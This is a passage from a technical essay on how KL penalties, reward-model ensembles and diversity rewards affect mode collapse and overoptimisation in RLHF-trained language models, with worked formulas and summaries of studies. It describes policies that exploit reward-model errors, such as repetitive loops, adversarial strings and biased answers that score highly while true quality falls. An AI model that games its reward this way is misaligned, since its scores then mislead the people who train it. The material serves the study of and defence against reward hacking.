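
$$J_\beta(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Define a new distribution by multiplying each output's base probability by the exponential of its score over $\beta$, then dividing by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

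Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log Z+\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$. Putting this in place of $r(y)$ cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

An exponential is never zero, so every output that the base model could write keeps some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But the penalty prevents only exact collapse, because an output's probability can still fall to $10^{-40}$, and no user would ever see such an output.

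### A Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the trained policy is the posterior. In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy is the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. For example, if the base model writes text A 60% of the time and text B 40% of the time, and A has a 0.5 chance of being inoffensive and B a 0.9 chance, multiplying each text's two probabilities gives 0.30 for A and 0.36 for B. The trained policy should therefore write A about 45% of the time and B about 55%.

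Korbak and colleagues argue that RLHF models keep much of the base model's fluency and variety because the KL penalty changes the objective from finding the best output to matching a distribution. They point out that reinforcement learning without the penalty leads to degenerate text, while Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a divergence without reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of RLHF. They therefore attribute RLHF's success to minimising a divergence rather than to maximising reward.

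In their reading, dividing the score by $\beta$ raises the evidence to the power $1/\beta$, as if that many independent judges had reached the same verdict. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of one point means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that a person prefers the higher-scoring output. With $\beta=1$, that gap multiplies the policy's odds of producing the higher-scoring output rather than the other by about 2.7. With $\beta=0.02$, it multiplies them by about $2.7^{50}$, as if fifty independent comparisons had all favored that output. But the fifty verdicts are copies of one estimate, so if the reward model is wrong about an output, all fifty are wrong.

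Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little help in choosing settings like $\beta$, and the choice matters a great deal.

### How collapse returns

Since $Z$ is the same for every output, it cancels when two outputs are compared:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\;e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}.$$

The same holds for two groups of outputs if the outputs within each group all have the same score. Suppose a family of degenerate outputs, such as one repeated note under various titles, scores 3 points above ordinary outputs. The table gives the odds of the degenerate family against everything else at the optimum.

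| Base probability of the family | $\beta=0.15$ | $\beta=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| $e^{-40}$ (about 4 in $10^{18}$) | $e^{-20}$, or 1 to 485 million | $e^{110}$ |
| $e^{-10}$ (about 1 in 22,000) | $e^{10}$, or 22,000 to 1 | $e^{140}$ |

Full collapse onto a family of outputs with a base probability of $e^{-40}$ raises the reward by 3 points but incurs a KL penalty of $40\beta$, which is 6 points at the higher setting of $\beta$ and 0.8 at the lower one. The policy therefore avoids the family at the higher setting and puts nearly all its probability on it at the lower one. For a moderately rare family, with a base probability of $e^{-10}$, the penalties are only 1.5 and 0.2 points, so the policy collapses onto it at both settings.

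The optimum changes abruptly from healthy to collapsed as $\beta$ falls. For the rarer family, the break-even value of $\beta$ is 0.075. The family has about 8% of the probability at 0.08 and about 95% at 0.07. A developer who lowers $\beta$ in steps could therefore reach the collapsed optimum with little warning.

These optima assume perfect training, but in a real run the policy must also discover the degenerate outputs. A run that scores two million outputs has practically no chance of sampling something with a base probability of $e^{-40}$, although the policy could get there gradually through outputs that also score well. Branwen's longest runs drew about 160,000 tunes, so a family with a base probability of $e^{-10}$ would have appeared about seven times even if the policy had never changed. Outputs that are fairly likely under the base model are therefore easier to discover, and collapsing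 onto them incurs a smaller KL penalty.

### Why repetition is cheap

The KL penalty on an output is the sum of the penalties on its tokens. The penalty for each token is larger when the base model gives that token a lower probability. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so after twenty repetitions of the same note, the most likely next token is usually that note again.

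Suppose a collapsed policy writes 200 copies of a note, and the base model gives each further copy a probability of 98%. The 200 copies add only about 4 to the KL divergence. If the base model enters the loop with probability $e^{-6}$, the total is about 10, as in the second row of the table. By contrast, 200 tokens to which the base model gives a probability of 1% each would add about 920.

There is some indirect evidence that loops incur little KL penalty. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* notes that models trained on prediction have long tended to fall into loops, and that beam search can make them do so sooner. Beam search looks for text to which the model assigns high probability, so this suggests that loops are among the most probable long texts. The base model's probabilities for Branwen's collapsed tunes would show how much this effect mattered in his runs.

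Adversarial text that isn't repetitive can incur a far larger KL penalty than repetitive text. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for token strings that Starling, a seven-billion-parameter reward model, would score highly. Their best string scored about 1.9 points above the average answer of Llama 2, which they treated as the base model. Llama 2 gave the string a log-probability of about −1,340, or roughly −10 for each of its 133 tokens. Collapsing onto it would raise the reward by more than the KL penalty only if $\beta$ were below about 0.0014.

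*Don't Peek at the Answer* proves that the KL penalty for degrading a policy's reasoning grows at least in proportion to the reasoning's length. The proof assumes that the policy departs from the base model at a constant fraction of positions. A loop does not meet that condition, because the base model would also continue it after the first few repeats.

### The two settings in the folk-tune runs

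Branwen's runs collapsed both under his weak penalty (a starting coefficient of 0.02 and a KL target of 25) and under OpenAI's original settings (0.15 and 6). The code keeps adjusting the coefficient, so the target probably matters more than the starting value in a long run.

A KL target limits how much probability a policy can move to a family of degenerate outputs. The probability shares below follow from the definition of KL divergence, for a policy that otherwise behaves like the base model.

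| Base probability of the family | Largest share with a target of 6 | Largest share with a target of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| $e^{-40}$ | 16% | 64% |
| $e^{-10}$ | 66% | 100% |

If the code had held the divergence at 6, the policy could have collapsed completely only onto a family with a base probability of at least $e^{-6}$, or about 1 in 400. The loops may have been that probable under the base model, or the adjustment may have failed to hold the divergence at the target. The code lowers the coefficient whenever the divergence is below the target and raises it again only gradually, so a long stretch below the target could have weakened the penalty a lot. That would fit the log in which a long steady state ended in an abrupt collapse, but one log isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

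The effect of the penalty also depends on output length. OpenAI's outputs in the task that Branwen adapted were 24 tokens long, so a target of 6 for the total divergence allowed 0.25 per token. His tunes were 256 tokens long, which left only 0.023 per token, so he had reason to complain that the original penalty stopped the policy from exploring. But a loop adds most of its divergence at the start. On long outputs, a limit on total divergence therefore restrains improvements spread over the whole tune more than it restrains a loop.

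### Does the objective itself specify collapse?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same formula as Korbak and colleagues but reach almost the opposite conclusion. They argue that, with commonly used settings, the penalised optimum is itself collapsed. If so, better optimisation would make the loss of variety worse.

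Their argument uses the ratio of two outputs' probabilities. If the base model finds two outputs equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, then with a KL coefficient of $\beta=0.001$ the higher-scoring one is more than $10^{43}$ times as likely under the optimal policy. If the two outputs have the same score, their ratio stays what it was in the base model, whatever the value of $\beta$. A correct answer that starts out 15 times rarer than another with the same score therefore remains 15 times rarer, even if the penalty is weakened.

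When two outputs differ in both score and base probability, exactly one value of $\beta$ makes them equally likely. In one toy problem, the two best regions had scores of 0.75 and 1.0 and base log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95. The formula predicts a switch at $\beta=0.25/1.90$, or about 0.132. In the trained policies, the preference switched between $\beta=0.15$ and $\beta=0.10$.

In another toy experiment, several answers were good. With a small $\beta$, the policy collapsed onto the highest-scoring one. With a large $\beta$, it covered more of the good answers but still missed some, and it also wrote more bad ones. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the scores of good but rare outputs, which is a form of diversity reward.

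The penalty replaces a single output with a distribution, as Korbak and colleagues argue, but this distribution can be nearly as narrow, as GX-Chen and colleagues argue. The two groups disagree mostly about how much the penalty achieves in practice, which depends on how large the score gaps are relative to $\beta$. A $\beta$ of 0.001 makes the penalty extremely weak when scores run from 0 to 1. Even at Ziegler and colleagues' starting value of 0.15, with scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1, scoring one standard deviation higher than another output multiplies an output's relative probability by about 800.

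However, the probability ratio between two outputs doesn't show how many outputs have nearly the highest score. If ten thousand outputs score within 0.001 of the best one, a policy with $\beta=0.001$ still uses all of them, and their relative probabilities change by less than a factor of three. GX-Chen and colleagues count a policy as diverse only if all high-scoring outputs have high probability, and a policy can fall well short of that without collapsing onto one output. Their analysis is strong evidence that a weak penalty gives little protection, but weaker evidence that ordinary runs end in single-output collapse.

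### Reversing the direction of the penalty

KL divergence is not symmetric, and some researchers attribute the loss of variety to the direction normally used. The usual penalty, the reverse KL, averages over the policy's outputs and penalizes those the base model would be unlikely to write. The forward KL averages over the base model's outputs instead, so it grows when the policy becomes unlikely to produce some of them. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute diversity loss to the reverse KL, which can be small even when a policy misses most of the target distribution. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) takes the same view.

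GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition applies to models too simple to match the target. A sufficiently flexible policy reaches the same target in either direction. They also distinguish between training towards a fixed target with the forward KL and adding a forward-KL penalty to the reward. The penalty has a different optimum,

$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_0(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

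where $\Lambda$ is the number, above the highest score, that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

The forward-KL optimum can collapse too. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that if the best strategy scores at least $\Delta$ above every other, the others together keep at most $\beta/\Delta$ of the probability. In the invented illustration, the ordinary outputs would keep at most 5% with $\beta=0.15$ and 0.7% with $\beta=0.02$, even when the degenerate family has a base probability of $e^{-40}$, which the reverse KL excluded at $\beta=0.15$. The forward KL preserves a little of the ordinary variety, but it is worse at excluding an adversarial output because it does not penalize outputs that are very improbable under the base model.

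Experiments on language models suggest that the direction of the KL penalty does affect how varied a model's good answers are. On the database questions in *The Choice of Divergence*, a model trained with a reverse-KL penalty converged on one style of solution, while a model trained with a forward-KL penalty kept several. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the reverse KL worked better for mathematics, probably because the forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. Comparisons like these are hard to interpret because, as GX-Chen and colleagues note, some GRPO implementations may have estimated the forward KL when their developers intended the reverse.

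### When the reward is only yes or no

If the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, a 3-point gap is impossible and all correct outputs tie. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the penalised optimum approaches the base model with its incorrect outputs removed and the rest kept in their original proportions, which he calls the filtered model. Weakening the penalty should therefore not reduce variety among correct outputs.

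The share of correct outputs at the optimum is

$$\mu=\frac{A\,e^{1/\beta}}{(1-A)+A\,e^{1/\beta}},$$

where $A$ is the base model's share. To get 90% correct answers from a base model that is right 10% of the time, $\beta$ should be about 0.23. If the base model is right half the time, 0.45 is enough. Values like 0.001 are far smaller than these targets need.

Dymetman argues that weak penalties still cause collapse because a real policy can't represent the filtered model exactly. It is much easier for a policy to learn to write one correct output every time than to keep thousands of them in the right proportions. With a small $\beta$, a slight gain in correctness outweighs any loss of variety, so training favours repeating the single output.

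He illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, which count as correct if the last token equals the first. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct. The policy chooses the last token knowing only the middle one, so it can be reliably correct only if the first token is predictable from the middle one. With $\beta=0.2$, the policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. With $\beta=0.1$, it put 97% on 000 alone.

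Dymetman presents the general argument as a qualitative prediction, not a proof. The example is also tiny, and its policy is far more limited than a transformer. Policies with the same limitation could come closer to the filtered model than the collapsed policy did, but the closest one by forward KL was correct only 39% of the time, while the collapsed policy was nearly always correct. A user who wanted correct answers would probably prefer the collapsed one. In a further test, the policy could represent the filtered model exactly, and the optimal policy gave varied outputs. When $\beta$ was small, the strong early pull towards correctness still led training away from that optimum, and the policy collapsed.

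The same formula applies to a yes-or-no judge that accepts some worthless outputs. If the base model solves a problem half the time and writes an accepted fragment once in 22,000 attempts, the fragment stays rare under the optimal policy because real solutions earn the same reward. If the base model instead solves the problem only once in a million attempts, fragments would make up nearly all of the optimal policy's outputs.

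### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which no KL penalty is strong enough. The errors in the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. $Z$ is then infinite for every $\beta$, so the optimum $\pi^*$ doesn't exist.

Suppose the chance that an output from the base model scores above $t$ is $1/t^2$. Outputs scoring above 1,000 then have a base probability of one in a million and an average score of 2,000. A policy that writes them 1% of the time and otherwise copies the base model raises its average score by about 20 points, at a KL divergence of 0.08. Outputs scoring above a million average two million. If the policy writes those instead, once in 100,000 attempts, it gains the same 20 points at a divergence of 0.00015. Nearly all its outputs still come from copying the base model, so people would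 notice no improvement. Kwa and colleagues prove that this is possible for any heavy-tailed reward and call it catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Such a policy hasn't collapsed onto one output, since it writes ordinary text nearly every time. The theorem shows that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that a higher score reflects better quality. But Kwa and colleagues also prove that average quality at the optimum grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks if quality and error are independent, neither has a heavy tail, and quality has no upper limit.

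The tests covered two reward models, Starling and one with 1.4 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 random sequences looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 texts from Llama 2. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random sequences were too. An adversarial search found no string that raised the reward enough to justify the added KL divergence. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would reach a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 points of reward.

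These results suggest that heavy tails were not a serious problem for those reward models. But Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption probably fails in practice, and it would fail if errors were larger on strange outputs. Zhang and colleagues later found gibberish that scored far above anything in their random samples, so sampling is a poor way to rule out extreme errors. In the earlier illustration, collapse required only a gap of 3 points and a family of outputs with a small enough KL penalty, even without a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, and capping the scores could also narrow such a gap.

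### Entropy bonuses and early stopping

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability across outputs. Sinha and colleagues point out that this is the same as a KL penalty with a uniform distribution in place of the base model. The optimal policy is proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so score gaps have the same exponential effect. GX-Chen and colleagues find the same collapse when $\beta$ is small.

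The entropy bonus rewards only variety. Unlike the KL penalty, it doesn't favor text that the base model would write, so it rewards random tokens as much as different tunes. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a completely random output of 256 tokens has an entropy of about 2,770 nats. If the bonus applies to whole outputs with a coefficient of 0.01, writing noise adds nearly 28 points to the reward. A coefficient small enough to avoid that may be too small to prevent collapse.

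Early stopping limits how far the policy moves by ending the run. It kept Branwen's last run from collapsing, but the tunes it produced were no better than the base model's. Stopping at the right time requires a measure of true quality, since the reward model's score keeps rising after quality has peaked. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping in their experiments. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward, though they warned that this might depend on their settings.

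### Do developers still use the penalty?

Practitioners differ on whether to use a KL penalty, mainly when training models on checked answers. The original GRPO objective, which DeepSeek used to train R1, includes one. Dymetman cites two 2025 papers that recommend dropping the penalty because it limits long chains of reasoning. The slide-deck agent that collapsed onto a reviewing tool was also trained without the penalty. Sinha and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that most practical methods still include some form of KL regularisation, and *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) also calls it common practice.

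A fixed penalty coefficient limits improvement if it is large and risks instability or reward hacking if it is small, according to Fan, Wei and colleagues in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*. Their method adjusts the coefficient automatically.

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* proposes a narrower penalty that applies only when the policy changes the relative probabilities of correct outputs. This discourages collapse onto one right answer while still letting the policy abandon wrong answers freely. It makes sense when a program can reliably check the answer. With a learned reward model, an adversarial output could count as correct, and the penalty would not discourage the policy from abandoning good outputs that the reward model underrates. The case for dropping or narrowing the penalty is therefore much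 weaker for learned rewards than for rewards based on reliable checks.

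## Reward-model ensembles

To reduce the effect of reward-model errors, developers train an ensemble of several reward models and combine their scores, hoping that an output which exploits one model's mistake will not score well on the others. A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move but leaves those errors in place.

The usual way to build an ensemble is to train copies of a reward model on the same comparisons with different random seeds, which set the starting values of the new final layer and the order of the data. The copies should agree on outputs whose scores the comparisons clearly determine. Their scores should vary more on outputs far from the rated data, where the scores depend on random differences in training. When the scores disagree, at least one is probably wrong.

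Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models disagree. They trained 25 reward models, each with three billion parameters, to score summaries of Reddit posts. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. They then used each model to select the best of 64 summaries and scored that summary with the other models. The selected summary scored 2.2 points higher than a random one under the model used to select it, but only about three-quarters of that gain remained under models built on a different pretrained network. Two models built on different pretrained networks gave the same summary the top score only 26% of the time.

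### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. With $k$ reward models giving scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ to an output, the combined score is the mean, the lowest score (the worst case), or the mean minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i r_i,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i r_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\big(r_i-R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2.$$

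Suppose three reward models score an ordinary output and an adversarial one, and only the first model has the error that the adversarial output exploits.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised ($\lambda=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Adversarial | 5.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.58 |

Under model 1 alone, the adversarial output leads by 4 points. Taking the mean cuts its lead to half a point but does not reverse it, because one large error can outweigh two sensible scores. The other two rules rank the ordinary output first. The variance penalty does this only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.08, so a developer who chose 0.01 would still be training towards the adversarial output.

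Pessimistic scoring can undervalue good outputs. Suppose a third output is excellent but unusual, and the models score it 3.0, 2.5 and 0.7. The worst-case rule ranks it below the ordinary output, although two of the three models score it far higher. The variance penalty with $\lambda=0.5$ still ranks it first, at 1.58.

The worst-case rule also works only if the models share a zero point, which training on comparisons does not set. If one model scored every output to a prompt 10 points higher than the others, that model would have no effect on the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

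The three rules are closer relatives than they look. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all of them from one pessimistic score,

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big),$$

where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. When $\beta$ is very large this is the mean, and when $\beta$ is close to zero it is the worst case. In between, a first approximation is the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance. With $\beta=0.15$, the formula gives the ordinary output 0.92 and the adversarial one −0.34, close to the worst-case scores. On this reading, a developer who weakens the KL penalty should also become more pessimistic about disagreement.

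### The first tests on language models

Coste and colleagues measured gold reward as in the 2022 overoptimisation study, using a gold model with seven billion parameters. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models it trained against had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In half of the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels at random, because human raters disagree at about that rate.

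Best-of-$n$ selection with the 44-million-parameter models used up to 12,500 outputs per prompt. All three rules ended with a higher gold reward than single reward models, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and variance-penalised rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean rule overoptimised when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO, and combining the two pessimistic rules with a KL penalty worked better than using either remedy alone. Without the penalty, the rules reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 removed it with no notable loss of gold reward, and in the noisy setting this held even when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. A policy trained against a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to avoid overoptimisation, which limited its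 improvement.

The researchers also tracked how much the reward models disagreed about the policy's outputs. With noisy labels, this variance grew about 2.5-fold during training under the mean rule, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty. This fits the explanation that the mean lets a policy move towards outputs that only some of the models overrate.

Choosing the single most accurate reward model would not have been a substitute for an ensemble, because differences in test loss did not predict which models a search would exploit. In one set of five, searching against the model with the worst loss did not lead to overoptimisation.

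### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble helps only when its members make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how different the members need to be. They pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times on the comparisons. From these they built two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a pretrain ensemble each come from a different pretrained network, while those of a fine-tune ensemble share one, as in Coste and colleagues' work.

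The table gives results for the Reddit summaries after PPO training, using the mean rule. A larger reward model evaluated the final policies, and its scores have no natural zero.

| Size of reward models | KL coefficient | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
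| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With the middle-sized models, weakening the KL penalty made the summaries worse under a single reward model or a fine-tune ensemble, but better under a pretrain ensemble. With the smallest models, it made them worse under all three. With the largest, both kinds of ensemble beat the single model by a similar amount, so the advantage of separate pretraining varied with model size. At that size, the advantage was clearer in best-of-64 selection, where the chosen summary beat the starting policy's 90% of the time with a pretrain ensemble, 87% with a fine-tune ensemble and 85% with a single model.

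These results are less favourable than Coste and colleagues'. This may be because Eisenstein and colleagues used comparisons by human raters instead of labels from a gold model, or because they trained a separate policy roughly to convergence at each penalty strength. They also found little difference between the combination rules, though the mean was usually the best or close to it. The judge may also have overrated the policies' outputs, since it was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models. According to a second judge not trained on those comparisons, further optimisation made the outputs worse in more cases.

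Some errors persisted in every ensemble. When the researchers trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the rated data to roughly 50%, although lists were about as common among rejected answers as among preferred ones. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the posts. News summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and dropped most of their numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. The ensemble members all gave these changes higher scores, so combining their scores did not prevent them.

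Eisenstein and colleagues explain this with an older finding that ensemble members disagree usefully about borderline cases but are often too confident, in the same direction, about inputs far from their training data. This makes ensembles less likely to prevent single-output collapse, since the collapsed outputs in the recorded cases were mostly unlike anything raters would have seen from the base model.

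The cost of shared errors has a simple formula. If each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between two members' errors is $\rho$, the error of the mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1k+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\right),$$

which is the variance that $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent models would give. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.98. No number of them is worth more than 2.

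Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, extend this to an output chosen by search. If the errors have light tails, the mean score overrates the output chosen from $K$ candidates by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log K}$ on average, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the mean's error (leaving aside any constant error for the prompt). If each member's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the search covers a million outputs, the bound is 5.3 points for a single model and 2.4 for five models with independent errors. If the five models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the bound is 4.1, and most of the benefit of using five models is lost.

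Afrin and Shihab also prove that a shared error cannot be detected from the members' scores alone. Suppose another output in the example scores 5.0, 5.2 and 4.8. It could be excellent, or it could be worthless, with all three models scoring it too high by the same amount. The scores are the same in either case, and their variance is 0.027, the same as for the ordinary output. All three rules rank this output first by about 4 points. Distinguishing the two cases requires a check from outside the ensemble, such as a human rating or a program that verifies the answer.

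### Cheaper ensembles

Five reward models take five times the memory of one, and each must score every output. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) avoid nearly all of this extra memory and computation by training one network with three final layers, or heads, that each give a score, and using the lowest. With a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, the policy reached about the same gold reward as with three separate reward models, while standard PPO against a single reward model overoptimised.

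The three heads read the same internal features, so an error in those features affects all of them. The pretraining experiments suggest this should make their mistakes more alike. But Ahmed and colleagues compared the heads with a fine-tune ensemble on one dataset and didn't look for errors that the heads shared. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members with their own small sets of added weights throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in the final layer.

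Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune several reward models from one pretrained network and average their parameters into a single reward model, which takes no more compute to run than one member. Averaging most pairs of neural networks would produce a useless model, but networks fine-tuned from the same starting point usually stay similar enough for it to work.

They tested it on Reddit summaries, with a large language model supplying the preferences. A policy trained against the average of six reward models beat one trained against the best single model in 79.4% of comparisons. It also did better than a policy trained on the mean score of two models, though for reasons of cost the researchers never tried a larger ensemble of that kind. Quality still rose and then fell as training went on, even with ten models in the average. Going from six to ten delayed the fall but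 did not raise the peak. (Ramé and colleagues call this fall a collapse, meaning that quality dropped, not that the outputs became identical.)

In their simplified model, a feature that a fraction $p$ of the training runs learns to use has weight $p$ when developers average the scores and $p^2$ when they average the parameters. A quirk that appears in one run out of ten therefore keeps a tenth of its influence with score averaging and a hundredth with parameter averaging. This suggests that averaging parameters reduces errors specific to a few runs more than averaging scores does, but that neither method reduces errors that every run learns, which keep their full weight.

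Averaging the members leaves one model that produces a single score, so disagreement between members can no longer serve as a warning. It also requires the members to share a pretrained network, which excludes the more varied ensembles that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Ensembles are now a standard baseline. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) tests its method against Coste and colleagues' three rules and against parameter averaging. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) includes an ensemble and a multi-head model in its comparisons, both built on an eight-billion-parameter language model.

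The least encouraging recent result comes from evaluators that differ in far more than their random seeds. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it with the average verdict of four language models from four developers. The reward curve was smoother than with one evaluator. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training, accuracy on school arithmetic problems fell while the reward kept rising. But the experiment used only the mean, and one of the four evaluators was the model in training, so a pessimistic rule with four outside evaluators might have held up better.

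Averaging parameters failed a different test in *Alignment Tampering* (2026), which studied biases that RLHF amplifies because the reward models have learned to prefer biased responses. Under PPO, responses became more biased with averaged reward models and with two other methods designed to resist reward hacking, but the bias grew much faster with the averaged models. All three gave biased responses higher scores than unbiased ones, a shared error of the kind that averaging preserves.

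*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calls the overhead of full ensembles prohibitive for large models that score outputs during training, and instead uses a single reward model that estimates how uncertain each score is. It is hard to tell from published work whether large developers agree. Coste, Eisenstein, Ahmed and their colleagues all used reward models of three billion parameters or fewer, so the gains they measured may differ at current model sizes. As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that ensembles delay overoptimisation, sometimes by a lot, but that errors shared by all members limit how much they help.

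### Why an ensemble still permits collapse

Every combination rule gives each output a single score, so without a KL penalty the best policy still produces the highest-scoring output every time. In the example with three reward models, a policy trained against model 1 alone always produces the adversarial output, while a policy trained against the lowest of the three scores always produces the ordinary output. The second policy is much better, but its outputs are no more varied.

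An ensemble can do more when combined with a KL penalty, because it can narrow the gaps between scores. In the earlier illustration, a degenerate family with a base probability of $e^{-10}$ and a lead of 3 points received nearly all of the optimal policy's probability at $\beta=0.15$. If an ensemble cuts the lead to 1 point, the odds are 28 to 1 against the family, and the policy no longer collapses onto it. This may partly explain why a small KL penalty was enough for Coste and colleagues when they used an ensemble.

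The ensemble does not similarly help preserve variety among good outputs. A gap of half a point between two good summaries still makes the higher-scoring one 28 times as likely relative to the other, whether the scores come from one reward model or five. The pessimistic rules could even reduce variety, since the outputs on which reward models agree are likely to be the conventional ones. That is a guess, and these studies did not make the measurements needed to test it.

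Coste and colleagues measured gold reward, win rates and disagreement between the reward models. Ahmed and colleagues plotted gold reward against KL divergence, and Ramé and colleagues relied on a larger reward model and a language-model judge. None of them reported how much a policy's outputs to the same prompt differed from one another. Eisenstein and colleagues came closest by counting answers formatted as lists, which detects drift towards a template. They also sampled five completions for every test prompt at regular points in training, but used them only to check whether the reward models agreed on their ranking. The same samples could have shown whether the completions were becoming more alike.

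Coste and colleagues printed a few answers. Asked for the nearest airport to Seattle, the policy trained with a single reward model wrote a long paragraph that repeatedly described the airport as a major hub and a popular destination. The ensemble-trained policies wrote shorter answers without that repetition. On a second prompt, though, the variance-penalised policy also repeated itself, saying several times that cloud computing gives quick and easy access to data. These repetitions are within single outputs, and one answer per prompt can't show whether a policy would give the same answer again.

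Nobody has run an ensemble on a case known to end in single-output collapse. Branwen's folk tunes would be a natural test case. Since the loops differed between runs, his successive reward models may not all have overrated the same loops, and a worst-case rule might then have rejected many of them. But all his reward models started from the same small GPT-2 and learned from overlapping ratings, so they may have shared some errors, and a single loop that every model overrated would have been enough for collapse.

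## Rewards for diversity

Like a single reward model, an ensemble gives the policy no incentive to vary its outputs. A diversity reward provides one by making part of each output's reward depend on the policy's other outputs. The same problem occurs in image generation, where Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *DiverseGRPO*, attribute the near-identical pictures that models produce late in training to scoring each image separately.

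Using the output's own probability takes the least extra computation, because training code already computes it. An entropy bonus is calculated from this probability, but a policy can increase the bonus by wording the same answer in different ways.

Another option is to compare each output with the rest of its batch, the outputs sampled for the same prompt in one round. This can catch paraphrases if the comparison is by meaning, but a small batch misses many repeats. For example, if the policy writes a particular text 5% of the time, only about 6% of batches of eight contain it more than once.

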